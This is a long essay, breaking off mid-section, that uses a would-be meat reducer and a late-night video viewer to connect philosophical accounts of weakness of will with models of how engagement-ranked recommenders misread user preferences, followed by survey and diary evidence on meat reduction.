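# Eating less meat and scrolling less: what two gaps between behaviour and endorsed preferences teach about recommender systems

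## Eating meat and scrolling against one's own wishes

Many people who eat meat would like to eat less of it, and many people who use video apps spend more time on them than they would choose on reflection. Philosophers have written about such gaps between behaviour and considered preferences since antiquity, mostly under the names of akrasia and weakness of will. These gaps now matter in practice because recommenders, the systems that select and order items for each user of a video feed or a food-delivery app, learn what people want largely from what people do.

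Suppose Martin means to eat less meat, mainly because of how farms treat animals. At lunch he sees lentil curry on the menu, thinks he ought to have it, and orders the burger. Ruth opens a video app at ten in the evening to watch one clip a friend sent her. The app starts another clip as soon as each one ends, and she keeps watching until eleven, when she puts the phone down, annoyed with herself. Nobody forced either of them, and both would say they had meant to do something else.

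### Akrasia and weakness of will

Akrasia is acting freely and knowingly against one's own judgement of what is best. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes the akratic man, traditionally translated as "incontinent", as someone who knows that what he does is bad and does it out of passion. The continent man also has bad appetites but refuses to follow them. Socrates had held that nobody acts against what he judges best, and that apparent cases come from ignorance. Aristotle objects that this contradicts the observed facts, but his own explanation concedes a good deal to Socrates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he compares the akratic person's knowledge to that of someone asleep or drunk, who can say the right words without fully understanding them.

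Regret matters in this account. In *Book 7* of the *Ethics*, the intemperate person stands by his choice and does not repent, whereas the person who lacks self-control is prone to regret. A contented burger eater is therefore not akratic, whatever anyone else thinks of his lunch. Aristotle also separates weakness, in which a person deliberates, chooses and then acts otherwise, from impetuosity, in which a person never deliberates and is sorry afterwards. Martin's lunch looks like weakness. Ruth's evening looks more like impetuosity, since at no point did she weigh one more clip against going to bed. (Aristotle had lasting dispositions in mind, so a single evening would not settle what sort of person she is.)

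The standard modern definition comes from a 1970 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out in full. A person acts incontinently in doing *b* if and only if they do *b* intentionally, believe that an alternative *a* is open to them, and judge that, all things considered, *a* would be better. Martin meets all three conditions, but Ruth may not, because she would have to judge, while watching, that going to bed would be better. If the thought of bed never crossed her mind, she had only an intention beforehand and regret afterwards.

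Davidson tried to explain how akrasia is possible. It seems plausible that people who judge *a* better than *b* want *a* more, and that people who want *a* more will do *a* if they believe they are free to do either and intentionally do one of them. Together, these principles appear to rule out cases like Martin's. Davidson's answer is that a judgement made "all things considered" is still relative to a set of reasons. Martin sees that his reasons, taken together, favour the curry, but he never reaches the unconditional conclusion that the curry is better, much as a detective may see that the evidence points to one suspect and still not conclude that the suspect did it. Martin does not contradict himself, but he acts irrationally because he breaks the principle that one should do what all the available reasons support. Most later philosophers find this account too narrow. Michael Bratman's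 counterexample is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine, says without qualification that it would be best to abstain, and keeps drinking.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare took a harder line, closer to that of Socrates. He held that if a person can do what he says he ought to do and doesn't, he does not really think he ought to. On this view, either Martin could not resist the burger, or his "ought" only reported what other people approve of. J. L. Austin gave the best-known reply to the idea that people who give in to temptation must be overpowered by it. He imagines taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert when his share is one, and points out that people often give in to temptation calmly, "even with finesse".

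The philosopher Richard Holton thinks most of this literature is about the wrong thing, at least if the aim is to understand what people ordinarily call weakness of will. His example in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* is a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but does not. The man is akratic, but for Holton, whether he is also weak-willed depends on whether he has resolved to stop. If he has repeatedly vowed to give up meat and keeps succumbing to steak, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, he is inconsistent, perhaps culpably so, but not weak-willed.

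On this account, a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires he expects to have later. Weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. The revision has to be unreasonable because giving up a silly resolution can be sensible. For example, someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, shows good sense if he drinks after one day.

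A person can also be weak-willed without being akratic. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* reports his view that people who give in to ordinary temptation have usually changed their minds about what is best by the time they do, while addicts often have not. Suppose Martin, reading the menu, persuades himself that one burger makes no difference to any animal. If he orders it, he acts on his judgement at that moment, so he is not akratic. But he is weak-willed in Holton's sense, because he has abandoned his resolution for the kind of reason it was meant to withstand. Holton's account also seems to fit Ruth better than Davidson's does. She had decided to watch one clip. If the pull of the next one made her drop that decision, she was weak-willed, whether or not she made any judgement about what was best. If she simply forgot the decision, she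 was not weak-willed even in Holton's sense.

### Wanting to want something else

Judgements and resolutions don't fully capture what bothers Martin, who would rather not be someone a burger can sway. Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of such attitudes in 1971, and lecture notes from Pomona College collect his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire or, in the wider usage that most writers follow, to be without one. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the first-order desire that moves them to act, and a second-order volition as the wish that a particular desire be one's will. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, without wanting the craving to lead to taking the drug.

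Martin wants the burger, which is a first-order desire. He also wishes that he did not want it, and that his concern for animals would determine what he orders. He could have only the second wish, since some people are happy to go on craving meat as long as they do not eat it. Ruth wants to see the next clip, but she also wants her desire for sleep to determine whether she watches it.

Frankfurt's examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to act on that desire, so when he takes it he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he would like to act on. All three take the drug, just as three people could watch the same clips for the same hour, one against her own wishes, one gladly and one without ever having thought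 about it.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this account to social media. Brown calls the agreement between a person's first-order and second-order desires "volitional alignment" and treats it as one part of being one's authentic self. Brown argues that current feeds frustrate their users' second-order desires because the signals they learn from carry little information about those desires. The argument is subject to the same dispute as the account it applies, over whether second-order desires should always prevail when the two conflict.

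### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

Economists and engineers use the word "preference" in more than one sense. A revealed preference is what a person is assumed to want, based on what they chose. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. A reflective or endorsed preference is what the person would stand by after thinking it over.

What a person does, what they say they want and what they would want on reflection can all differ. Martin orders burgers at lunch. When a colleague asks, he says he wants to stop eating meat altogether, partly because he has just seen a documentary and partly because the colleague is vegan. If he spent an afternoon thinking about the animals, his budget and Sunday lunch with his parents, he might settle on meat once a week and be content with that. Ruth watches clips for an hour and says she would like to delete the app, but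 on reflection she would keep it, watch for twenty minutes and still see her friends' clips. What people say is evidence of what they would endorse on reflection, and often the best evidence available, but mood, politeness and haste all affect it.

Companies that run feeds have had reason to trust what users do over what they say. Krycho, in *Revealed and Stated Preferences*, quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who writes that Facebook knows better than anyone that revealed preference is "a far more powerful indicator" than stated preference. Users say they want a feed without an algorithm, but scroll more when they get one with an algorithm. Krycho accepts this observation and adds that anyone's eating and exercise habits would show a similar split, but he rejects treating the behaviour as a guide to what people ought to be given. Treating it that way resembles Hare's view of moral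 judgement, because if actions show what a person really thinks best, the person has no grounds for complaint.

The alternatives also have problems. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) is a dialogue whose characters argue over what a system should maximise. One wants to help people get what will fulfil them, even if they have not yet realised what that is. Another protests that people do not want to live like saints. The dialogue also raises the worry that overriding someone's present desires for the sake of "ideal" ones that a system has inferred is disrespectful.

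### How a recommender ranks

A recommender on a large platform has far too many items to examine each one closely for each user, so it works in stages. Brown, drawing on a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, gives four:

1. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules.
2. Candidate generation cuts what remains, possibly millions of items, to about 500 that might plausibly interest this user.
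3. Ranking gives each candidate a score, based mainly on how the user is likely to respond to it.
4. Re-ranking adjusts the order, for example so that one creator does not fill the whole screen.

The ranking stage matters most for Ruth. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), the models used there are more complex and need more computation than those that pick the candidates, which is practical because they handle fewer items. They use information about the user, the item and the situation, such as the time of day and the user's recent activity. From this they predict several things at once, such as the chance of a click and the time the user will spend. The system combines the predictions into one score and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest.

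Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula that adds the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time. It then subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait.

This example uses invented figures, with viewing time in minutes. Suppose Ruth has a 20% chance of pressing "like" on a short cooking lesson, a 5% chance of commenting on it and a 2% chance of sharing it, and will probably watch for half a minute. The lesson scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 2.00 = 2.55. For a compilation of pranks, the chances are 5%, 1% and 1%, but she will probably watch for a minute and a half, so it scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 6.00 = 6.18. Even if the system estimates a 20% chance that the compilation is clickbait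 and takes off 2 points, it scores 4.18 and ranks above the cooking lesson, which Ruth is four times as likely to "like".

Real systems differ in their details. For short video, *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) describes ranking by expected watch time or the fraction of a clip that the user is expected to finish, together with likes, comments and shares. The social network X released the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The documentation from xAI, X's parent company, describes a feed that draws posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider network, predicts how the user will engage with each post, and takes a weighted sum of the predictions. PPC Land lists 15 predicted actions. Some are negative, such as blocking an account or marking a post "not interested", so users can object to particular accounts or posts. But Ruth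 might enjoy every item and still wish that she had stopped after the first, and no action on the list corresponds to that wish.

Similarly, a food-delivery app that ranked dishes by how likely Martin was to order them would rank burgers higher the more of them he bought.

### The meat paradox, and why writers on media reach for food

Martin's case, unlike Ruth's, involves the "meat paradox". Psychologists use this term for the fact that people care about animals and also eat them, and for the thinking that makes the two compatible. Some people avoid connecting the dish with the animal. Others play down how much a cow or a pig can feel, or tell themselves that meat is natural and that everyone needs it. Such thinking can remove the conflict altogether. The person then no longer judges that eating less meat would be better, and so is not akratic. Meat reducers, who eat meat but intend to eat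 less of it, still feel the conflict at least some of the time. The same person can also feel the conflict one day and explain it away the next.

Writers on media have long explained feeds by comparing them to food. The newsletter Slow Boring does so at length. Its author says that his wish to stop snacking is his authentic preference, and that he is deceiving himself when he sees chips at a party and thinks one won't hurt. He suspects that Silicon Valley executives, who tend to be slim, believe overeating shows what people really want and talk of eating prudently is empty signalling. On that view, the talk uses Hare's "ought" that merely reports other people's approval. He also compares engineers who make apps more compulsive to food scientists who make Doritos more compulsive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, builds a formal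 model of the problem and uses the example of a bowl of chips that someone keeps refilling. Critics of the attention economy, such as the former Google designer Tristan Harris, often use the image of junk food.

The image is persuasive because nearly everyone has overeaten. It does not prove much by itself, because the newsletter only asserts that the wish to stop is the authentic one, and a reader who sides with Hare will not be persuaded. The comparison does reasonably support the claim that the two situations have the same structure. A person has conflicting wants, someone else has arranged the menu or the feed, and the record of what the person picked shows only which want they acted on. This does not imply that the stakes are equal. An hour of lost sleep matters far less than the life of a farmed animal, and both are different from a heart attack at fifty.

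The newsletter also uses food to illustrate two separate wishes without distinguishing them. Its example of a person failing himself is overeating, while its example of worthwhile food science is a meat substitute that would spare billions of animals. Dieters who give in to the chips harm themselves later, and can weigh that harm against the pleasure. When Martin gives in, he may lose only some peace of mind, since the harm falls on animals he will never meet. He can also relieve his discomfort by thinking less of them, whereas a dieter still sees the result on the bathroom scales. Ruth loses her own evening and sleep, so in this respect she is closer to the dieter than to Martin.

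## Why behaviour alone cannot show what people want

Ruth's app has a complete record of what she watched and for how long, but people who want different things can leave the same record. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy videos of that kind and want more, or may have found this one eye-catching but think watching it was a waste of time. The user may also have hated it and watched anyway, or stopped scrolling because a spouse started talking. A recommender that has only the twelve seconds cannot tell these cases apart, and will probably show more videos of the same kind in all of them. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that actions in general are a poor guide to preferences.

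A well-meaning platform might not work out what its users want even if it watched them for much longer than twelve seconds. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that cares only about making its users happy. It still goes wrong, because it treats longer sessions as evidence of happier users.

### The host's mistake

In their opening example, a party guest has eaten nearly all of a bowl of chips, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have refilled it. So a host who assumes that people want whatever they eat will do well with salad but badly with chips, even though the empty bowl looks the same in both cases.

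In his Nobel lecture, the economist Richard Thaler tells an earlier story of this kind. As a graduate student, he put out a large bowl of cashews before dinner, and his guests quickly ate half of it. He hid the bowl in the kitchen, and everyone thanked him. The guests, who were economists, then wondered why they were pleased, because standard theory holds that an extra option can't make people worse off, since they can always turn it down. Thaler and Hersh Shefrin later explained such cases by describing a person as both a far-sighted "planner" and a "doer" who cares only about present pleasure. The planner is glad the nuts are gone because the doer would have kept eating them.

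Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also divide the user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a forward-looking self, "system 2". They use these labels without relying on the psychological theories behind them.

### How the model works

In the model, a user consumes items one after another, as Ruth does with clips. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants something from the session.
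- *W* is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the time one item takes. For Ruth, this is mostly sleep.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is moreishness, the chance that an item pulls the user on to the next one whether or not the reflective self wants to continue.

Ruth's impulsive self reacts first. If a clip appeals to it, she goes on to the next clip without considering whether to leave. Her reflective self decides whether to leave only when a clip doesn't appeal to her impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that she might not be able to stop later.

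We can work out what a visit is worth by splitting it at the moment when Ruth's reflective self has had enough. Until then, each clip brings her a net gain of *v* − *W*. After each clip, she has a 1 − *q* chance of having had enough, so she wants 1/(1 − *q*) clips on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Her expected gain from the first part of the visit is therefore (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*).

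After that, she gets nothing from the clips and loses *W* on each. She watches at least one unwanted clip with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. Adding these up gives an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted clips, which cost her *pW*/(1 − *p*). The expected utility of a visit, E[S], and its expected length in items, E[T], are therefore:

E[S] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

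E[T] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the first expression is negative, Ruth does better to stay away, and both her utility and her session length are zero.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8. Ruth then wants five clips on average, and each is worth 0.5 more to her than the sleep it replaces. The table shows what happens as the clips become more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Wanted clips | Unwanted clips | Session length | Utility |
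|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Above a moreishness of 5/7, a visit would leave Ruth worse off, so she quits. A platform that gradually raised moreishness and tracked session length would see her sessions lengthen steadily until she quit. The paper compares this to going "cold turkey", and notes that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. It also proves that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. This is because the platform can keep lengthening sessions by adding moreishness as long as a visit is still worth something to the user.

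The sudden exit depends on the generous assumption that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Ruth opened the app for one clip and stayed for an hour, so she may not be good at this. If she kept opening an app with *p* = 0.8, she would watch nine clips per visit and lose 1.5 units of utility each time. The platform would then record its longest sessions yet and, because she hadn't left, would not even have her departure as a warning.

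### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

Suppose the platform changes its feed and Ruth's average session grows from five clips to six. At least three different changes could have caused this.

| Change to the feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Clips hold her interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Clips are more moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
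| Clips are more moreish and more valuable | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6 | 3.5 |

The platform records the same six clips each time, although two of the changes leave Ruth better off and the other leaves her worse off. Platforms usually test a change by showing it to some users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. If the test measured session length, it could not tell these changes apart, because *v* does not appear in the formula for session length. If each clip became twice as valuable to Ruth but did not hold her interest for longer, she would gain a great deal and the platform would record the same session length.

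The last row of the table matters because moreishness and value often rise together. A well-edited cooking lesson may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. Suppose *v* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to *p*. Ruth's utility climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at *p* = 0.5. Beyond that point, the unwanted clips lower her utility more than the better editing raises it. At *p* = 0.8 she watches nine clips and her utility is down to 1.7, and at about 0.86 she watches almost eleven and her utility is zero. Session length rises the whole way, so the platform can't use it to detect when it has passed the best point. But removing all moreishness would also leave her worse off than she could be.

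A feed can also serve users poorly when no impulsive self is involved. The paper proves that when the feed with the longest sessions differs from the feed that is best for the user, the first feed must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *p* = 0, *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.2, Ruth would watch ten videos and gain 2, which is less than she gained from five clips at the start.

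In the salad case, where no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result they could have. But a platform cannot tell from session length whether it is in that case.

Platforms have other data, such as how many people open the app. People differ in what else they could be doing, so they differ in *W*. With the numbers used above, a feed with no moreishness is worth opening for anyone whose *W* is below 1.5. At *p* = 0.5 the limit falls to 1.25, and at 5/7 it falls to 1. People with better things to do stop opening the app first, while those who remain stay longer. Fewer visitors and longer sessions are therefore a sign of moreishness. But these are still behavioural data, and the platform can draw this inference only by assuming something about how people decide to open an app. The inference fails if most users misjudge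 their visits as Ruth does.

### Platforms and restaurants

Restaurants also choose what to offer people, and some of their dishes are hard to stop eating. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* draws two distinctions between restaurants and online platforms. Restaurants know the nutritional content of their food, whereas platforms usually can't observe how much good their content does anyone and have to estimate it from proxies. Platforms also choose from an enormous range of items, and people invent new types of content every day, while new foods reach the market fairly slowly. A platform that searches millions of clips for whatever keeps people watching is more like a party host who can engineer chips to maximise how many the guests eat than one who can buy a different brand.

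A food-delivery app can identify which dishes contain meat far more reliably than a video app can identify which clips Ruth will regret watching. But the ingredients don't show whether Martin is happy with his beef burger or wishes he had ordered the curry.

### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) develops the argument with another food example, a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The manufacturer earns money only from selling pantries, so it wants its customers to be happy with them in the long run. The pantry always keeps milk in stock, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But this owner cannot resist Doritos, and has been limiting how many they eat by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects how fast the bags empty and replaces them with large bags, then with more large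 bags, until the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

Suppose Martin buys a pantry that orders food based on what he eats. He wants to eat less meat, so he stocks it with lentils and chickpeas for the week and one pack of sausages for Sunday. On Tuesday he gets home late and fries the sausages because they are quick. The pantry detects an empty pack and an untouched bag of lentils, so it orders two packs of sausages. The next time he is tired, there are sausages in the fridge, and he eats those too. After two months the pantry has stopped ordering chickpeas. Its predictions have been accurate throughout, since Martin eats nearly everything it buys. But his neighbour, who loves sausages and doesn't want to eat fewer, could have produced the same data.

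Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem because the designer has to infer a mental state, such as a preference, from data that contain only behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long sound takes to return, and the crew can turn those times into distances only because physicists know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. More return times would not replace that knowledge. Similarly, another thousand of Martin's dinners would help the pantry predict when he will eat sausages, but not whether he is glad that he did. For that, the designer needs a theory of how people come to eat things they would rather not eat.

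The pantry's orders also change the behaviour it learns from. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what people see and so how they behave next. Lerman adds that quick reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, which makes them easier to predict, so an algorithm designed to predict accurately will favour them. Martin is probably tired in the evening more regularly than he thinks about farming. Lerman's paper is an argument, but it cites an experiment that illustrates the loop, the MusicLab study, in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that did well early became more visible and increased their lead, and their quality, which the researchers measured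 separately, was a poor predictor of which songs became most popular.

Kleinberg et al. also describe a real case, an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers took account of how much the content interested the user. In India, it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups of friends equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people scroll through a feed almost automatically, with biases they would not endorse, and that the algorithm learned those biases from them. The audit suggests that a feed can depart from what users say they want when it learns from quick behaviour. It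 is not evidence about moreishness, because it concerns bias and Ruth's problem is stopping.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies mathematically whether users can teach an algorithm what they want. In its model, which builds on the earlier one, the reflective self decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive self decides how much to consume. Suppose the pantry is designed to maximise how much Martin eats, and that he eats 300 grams when he starts on sausages but only 120 grams when he starts on lentils. To make lentils the better choice for the pantry, he must accept sausages less than 40% of the time (120/300). Each time he refuses, he gives up a meal he would have enjoyed to some extent, and he benefits only later. Shirali proves that users succeed only if they look far enough ahead, and that the algorithm otherwise steers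 them towards its own objective. Other users' behaviour also matters, because it shapes the algorithm's initial predictions.

A small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click, makes the task much easier. Martin, for example, could press a button after eating sausages that he does not want the pantry to replace. Without the button, he has to teach the pantry by leaving the sausages alone, which he finds difficult. In the model, his reflective self has full control over whether to start, whereas the owner in the Doritos example eats them whenever they are within reach.

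The pantry can be useful even when its owner's motives are unclear. Kleinberg et al. suggest that it could supply all the fruit and vegetables its owner eats but stay "open to multiple possible motivations" about the Doritos. If it treated Martin's sausages the same way, it might keep the order at one pack or ask him. Some researchers go further and build recommenders that estimate temptation and value separately.

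### How well the model fits meat

In the model, users lose out by continuing after they have had enough. Some evidence suggests that the same can happen with meat. In *Smaller meat portions contribute the most to reducing meat consumption*, Vonderschmidt, Jaacks and colleagues (2024) analysed food diaries from about 15,000 people in the United Kingdom. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, average meat consumption fell from 103 to 86 grams a day. Smaller portions accounted for 52% of the fall, and fewer days with meat for 24%. However, the figures cover everyone, not just people who were trying to cut down, and shops and restaurants may have made portions smaller without anyone deciding to eat less.

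*Effectiveness of an Online Programme to Tackle Individual's Meat Intake through SElf-regulation* (Frie, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with people who ate meat at least five times a week and wanted to eat less. For four weeks, participants in the programme group planned one action a day from a list of 26. They chose "double the veg, halve the meat" 187 times, which fits the idea that they had a target amount and were overshooting it. But they chose to make at least one main meal vegetarian 257 times and to eat no red meat 183 times. On those occasions their target was zero, either for meat at that meal or for red meat. They chose to give up animal products for a whole day only twice.

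The basic model cannot describe someone who regrets the first bite. Its reflective self decides whether to begin, and begins only when the session as a whole is worth it. Suppose a portion of meat is worth 1.5 to Martin as food and *W* is 1, as before, but he subtracts 0.7 from each portion's value for the harm to animals. Each portion then leaves him 0.2 worse off by his own standards, starting with the first, whereas Ruth's first five clips are worth watching. According to the model, Martin would never order meat, yet he had the burger.

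Studies of meat eaters suggest that Martin is not unusual. In *Exploring when reducers and non-reducers eat red meat*, people described occasions on which they had eaten red meat. Both groups saw it as a treat, but among reducers the pleasure often conflicted with concerns about animals and the environment, which led to guilt and disappointment. The conflict can also start before the meal. *Disentangling the meat paradox* reports a study by Pauer and colleagues that followed omnivores through their daily lives and found that they felt torn about meat especially when they were deciding what to eat. In Thaler's model, though not in Kleinberg's, the planner uses guilt to restrain the doer. Thaler calls guilt a tax on consumption because it makes each bite less enjoyable, so someone who guiltily breaks a resolution not to eat burgers also enjoys the burger less.

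An extension of the Kleinberg model fits Martin's lunch better. In it, the user looks through a set of previews, such as video thumbnails, in random order and immediately takes the first one that appeals to the impulsive self. The reflective self chooses only if none does. If each of ten dishes has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice, the chance that at least one will do so is 65%. With twenty dishes it is 88%. Martin can therefore order a burger that he would have rejected on reflection, and a longer menu makes that more likely. The fit is still imperfect because the model assumes that the reflective self can always protect itself by staying away, as Ruth could by deleting her app, whereas Martin has to eat lunch.

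The model could also apply to a week of dinners instead of a single meal. Martin might decide on reflection that he wants meat once a week, and every further meat dinner would then be like one of Ruth's unwanted clips. But in the model, each item pulls the user straight on to the next. A burger on Monday probably doesn't lead to another on Tuesday the way one clip leads to the next. Habit or a badly stocked fridge seems a likelier cause of the extra meat dinners.

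The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan adopt this perspective without arguing for it, and whether that self deserves such authority is a separate question. In the model, *p* is the chance that the impulsive self enjoys an item, but none of this enjoyment counts towards E[S]. The utility of zero that the formula gives Ruth at *p* = 5/7 therefore leaves out any fun she had while she was failing to stop. Kleinberg et al. use a similar standard, defining preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

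A further difficulty with meat is that deliberation does not always favour restraint. The reducers who felt guilty about eating red meat also offered justifications for it. Martin reasons his way to the burger with the excuse that one makes no difference. If the restaurant's app asked him at that moment what he wanted on reflection, he might well say the burger.

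## Measuring the gap between what people do and what they endorse

Martin might have given a different answer if the restaurant's app had asked him a week earlier or the next morning. Similarly, researchers who study people like him measure a larger or smaller gap between behaviour and endorsed preferences depending on when they ask, how they word the question and which answers they count.

Researchers have four main methods for studying the gap between what people do and what they endorse. They can survey people about what they want in general, ask whether they regret a particular meal or session, compare what they choose in advance with what they choose on the spot, or look at records of what they bought or watched. None of these methods measures a reflective preference directly, and they can produce very different results for the same person.

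### General surveys

Eating Better's *Public attitudes survey 2025* (2025) found that 66% of the 1,733 UK adults surveyed were open to eating less meat, with 39% answering "yes" and 27% answering "maybe". Eating Better, an alliance of 70 organisations that wants people to eat less and better meat, ran the survey with the Food Foundation.

Laffan, Lades and Delaney (2023), in *Paths that lead astray*, got a much lower figure from a stricter question. In October 2021 they asked 1,492 UK residents whether they intended to reduce their meat consumption in the coming four weeks. They counted "probably yes" and "definitely yes" but not "might or might not". About one in five meat eaters had such an intention. (The text of the results gives 20.3% of 1,395 meat eaters, while the table adds up to 279 out of 1,296, or 21.5%.)

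The surveys are four years apart and used different samples, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. Martin could truthfully say he was open to eating less meat without planning to change anything, whereas if he says he intends to eat less in the next four weeks, he has set himself a goal he could fail to meet.

The wording therefore also determines how large the gap looks. In the Eating Better survey, 22% of people said they were eating less meat than a year earlier, and 10% said they were eating more. The gap between the 22% and the 66% who were open to eating less is 44 percentage points, or 17 without the "maybes". There is no gap between the 22% and the one in five who intended to cut down within four weeks, although these may not be the same people.

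Most respondents thought that less than 40% of the population was open to eating less meat. Eating Better concludes that people underestimate each other's willingness, but this also depends on counting the "maybes". If only a "yes" counts, the true figure is 39%, and the respondents were about right.

A German poll shows the gap more cleanly, because the same people answered both questions. According to taz's *Umfrage zum Fleischkonsum* (2026), the polling company YouGov found that 27% of meat eaters planned to eat less meat and sausage in the near future, while 43% agreed that eating less meat, sausage and fish would do them good. Adding fish may have changed some answers, but the first question still measures something like an intention, and the second something like a judgement about what would be better. Many people have the judgement without the intention, as Holton's account of weakness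 of will would predict.

The share is lower again across 18 countries, most of them in Europe. EIT Food's *Europe wants to eat better, so why isn't it happening?* (2026) reports that 13% of 19,954 people surveyed in the summer of 2025 intended to eat fewer animal-based foods. That category includes milk and eggs, so someone who planned to give up only sausages might not have thought it applied to them.

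The newest American figures vary just as widely. A Harris Poll in June 2026 found that 62% of meat eaters were open to eating less meat, according to Humane World for Animals' *New poll shows most Americans are willing to make a weekly meat-for-beans* (2026). Only 22% of shoppers in FMI's *meat trends shaping the marketplace* (2025) said they were actually cutting back, as did 24% of consumers in a 2025 survey by the research firm Datassential, described in Green Queen's *A Quarter of Americans Are Limiting Meat*. Humane World for Animals campaigns against factory farming, and FMI represents the food industry. Each published the kind of figure that suits it, and both can be accurate.

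A question can also raise the number by giving people a reason to say yes. In October 2026, 69% of UK adults said they would be open to eating less meat and dairy to make the food system more secure, according to Plant Based News' *Most People In The UK Would Cut Meat And Dairy*. Asking about two things at once can raise the number too. In an older survey by the Sentience Institute, a think tank, 54% of Americans agreed that they were trying to eat fewer animal-based foods and more plant-based ones. Someone who had added vegetables but kept all the meat had no accurate way to answer. The 54% also leaves out people who had no opinion.

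Surveys about media have similar problems. In the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025), 45% of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022, and 44% said they had cut back. In a 2024 Harris Poll that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped design, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 said they wished TikTok had never been invented, and 15% said the same about YouTube.

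Ruth could say that she spends too much time on her app and still be glad it exists. She could also wish nobody had invented it but keep using it because her friends do. The company couldn't learn from either answer which clips to stop showing her, or when.

### Regret about a particular meal or session

General intentions also don't specify which meals a person means to change. Someone who intends to eat less meat this month may never have intended to skip the Sunday roast, in which case eating it isn't a failure. Laffan and colleagues designed the rest of their study to address this weakness by asking people about individual meals and whether they regretted them.

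The researchers recruited 633 meat reducers, some from the representative sample and others from a further round of screening. On up to two days, participants wrote short notes about the previous day's breakfast, lunch and dinner. They then answered questions about each meal, including where they ate, who was with them, and whether they had wanted or eaten meat. If they had eaten meat, they rated their regret from 1 ("not at all") to 5.

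The participants described 2,777 meals. They wanted meat at 33.1% of them (35.3% in an appendix table), ate it at 26.9%, and ate it with some regret at 12.5%. "Wanting" could mean anything from a strong craving to a feeling that some meat would be nice.

The reducers felt some regret about roughly 46% of the meals at which they ate meat (12.5 divided by 26.9) and none about the other 54%. If regret is a good guide, a delivery app that treated every burger a reducer ordered as a mistake would be wrong more often than right, but it would also often be wrong if it treated every burger as a sign of what the customer wanted.

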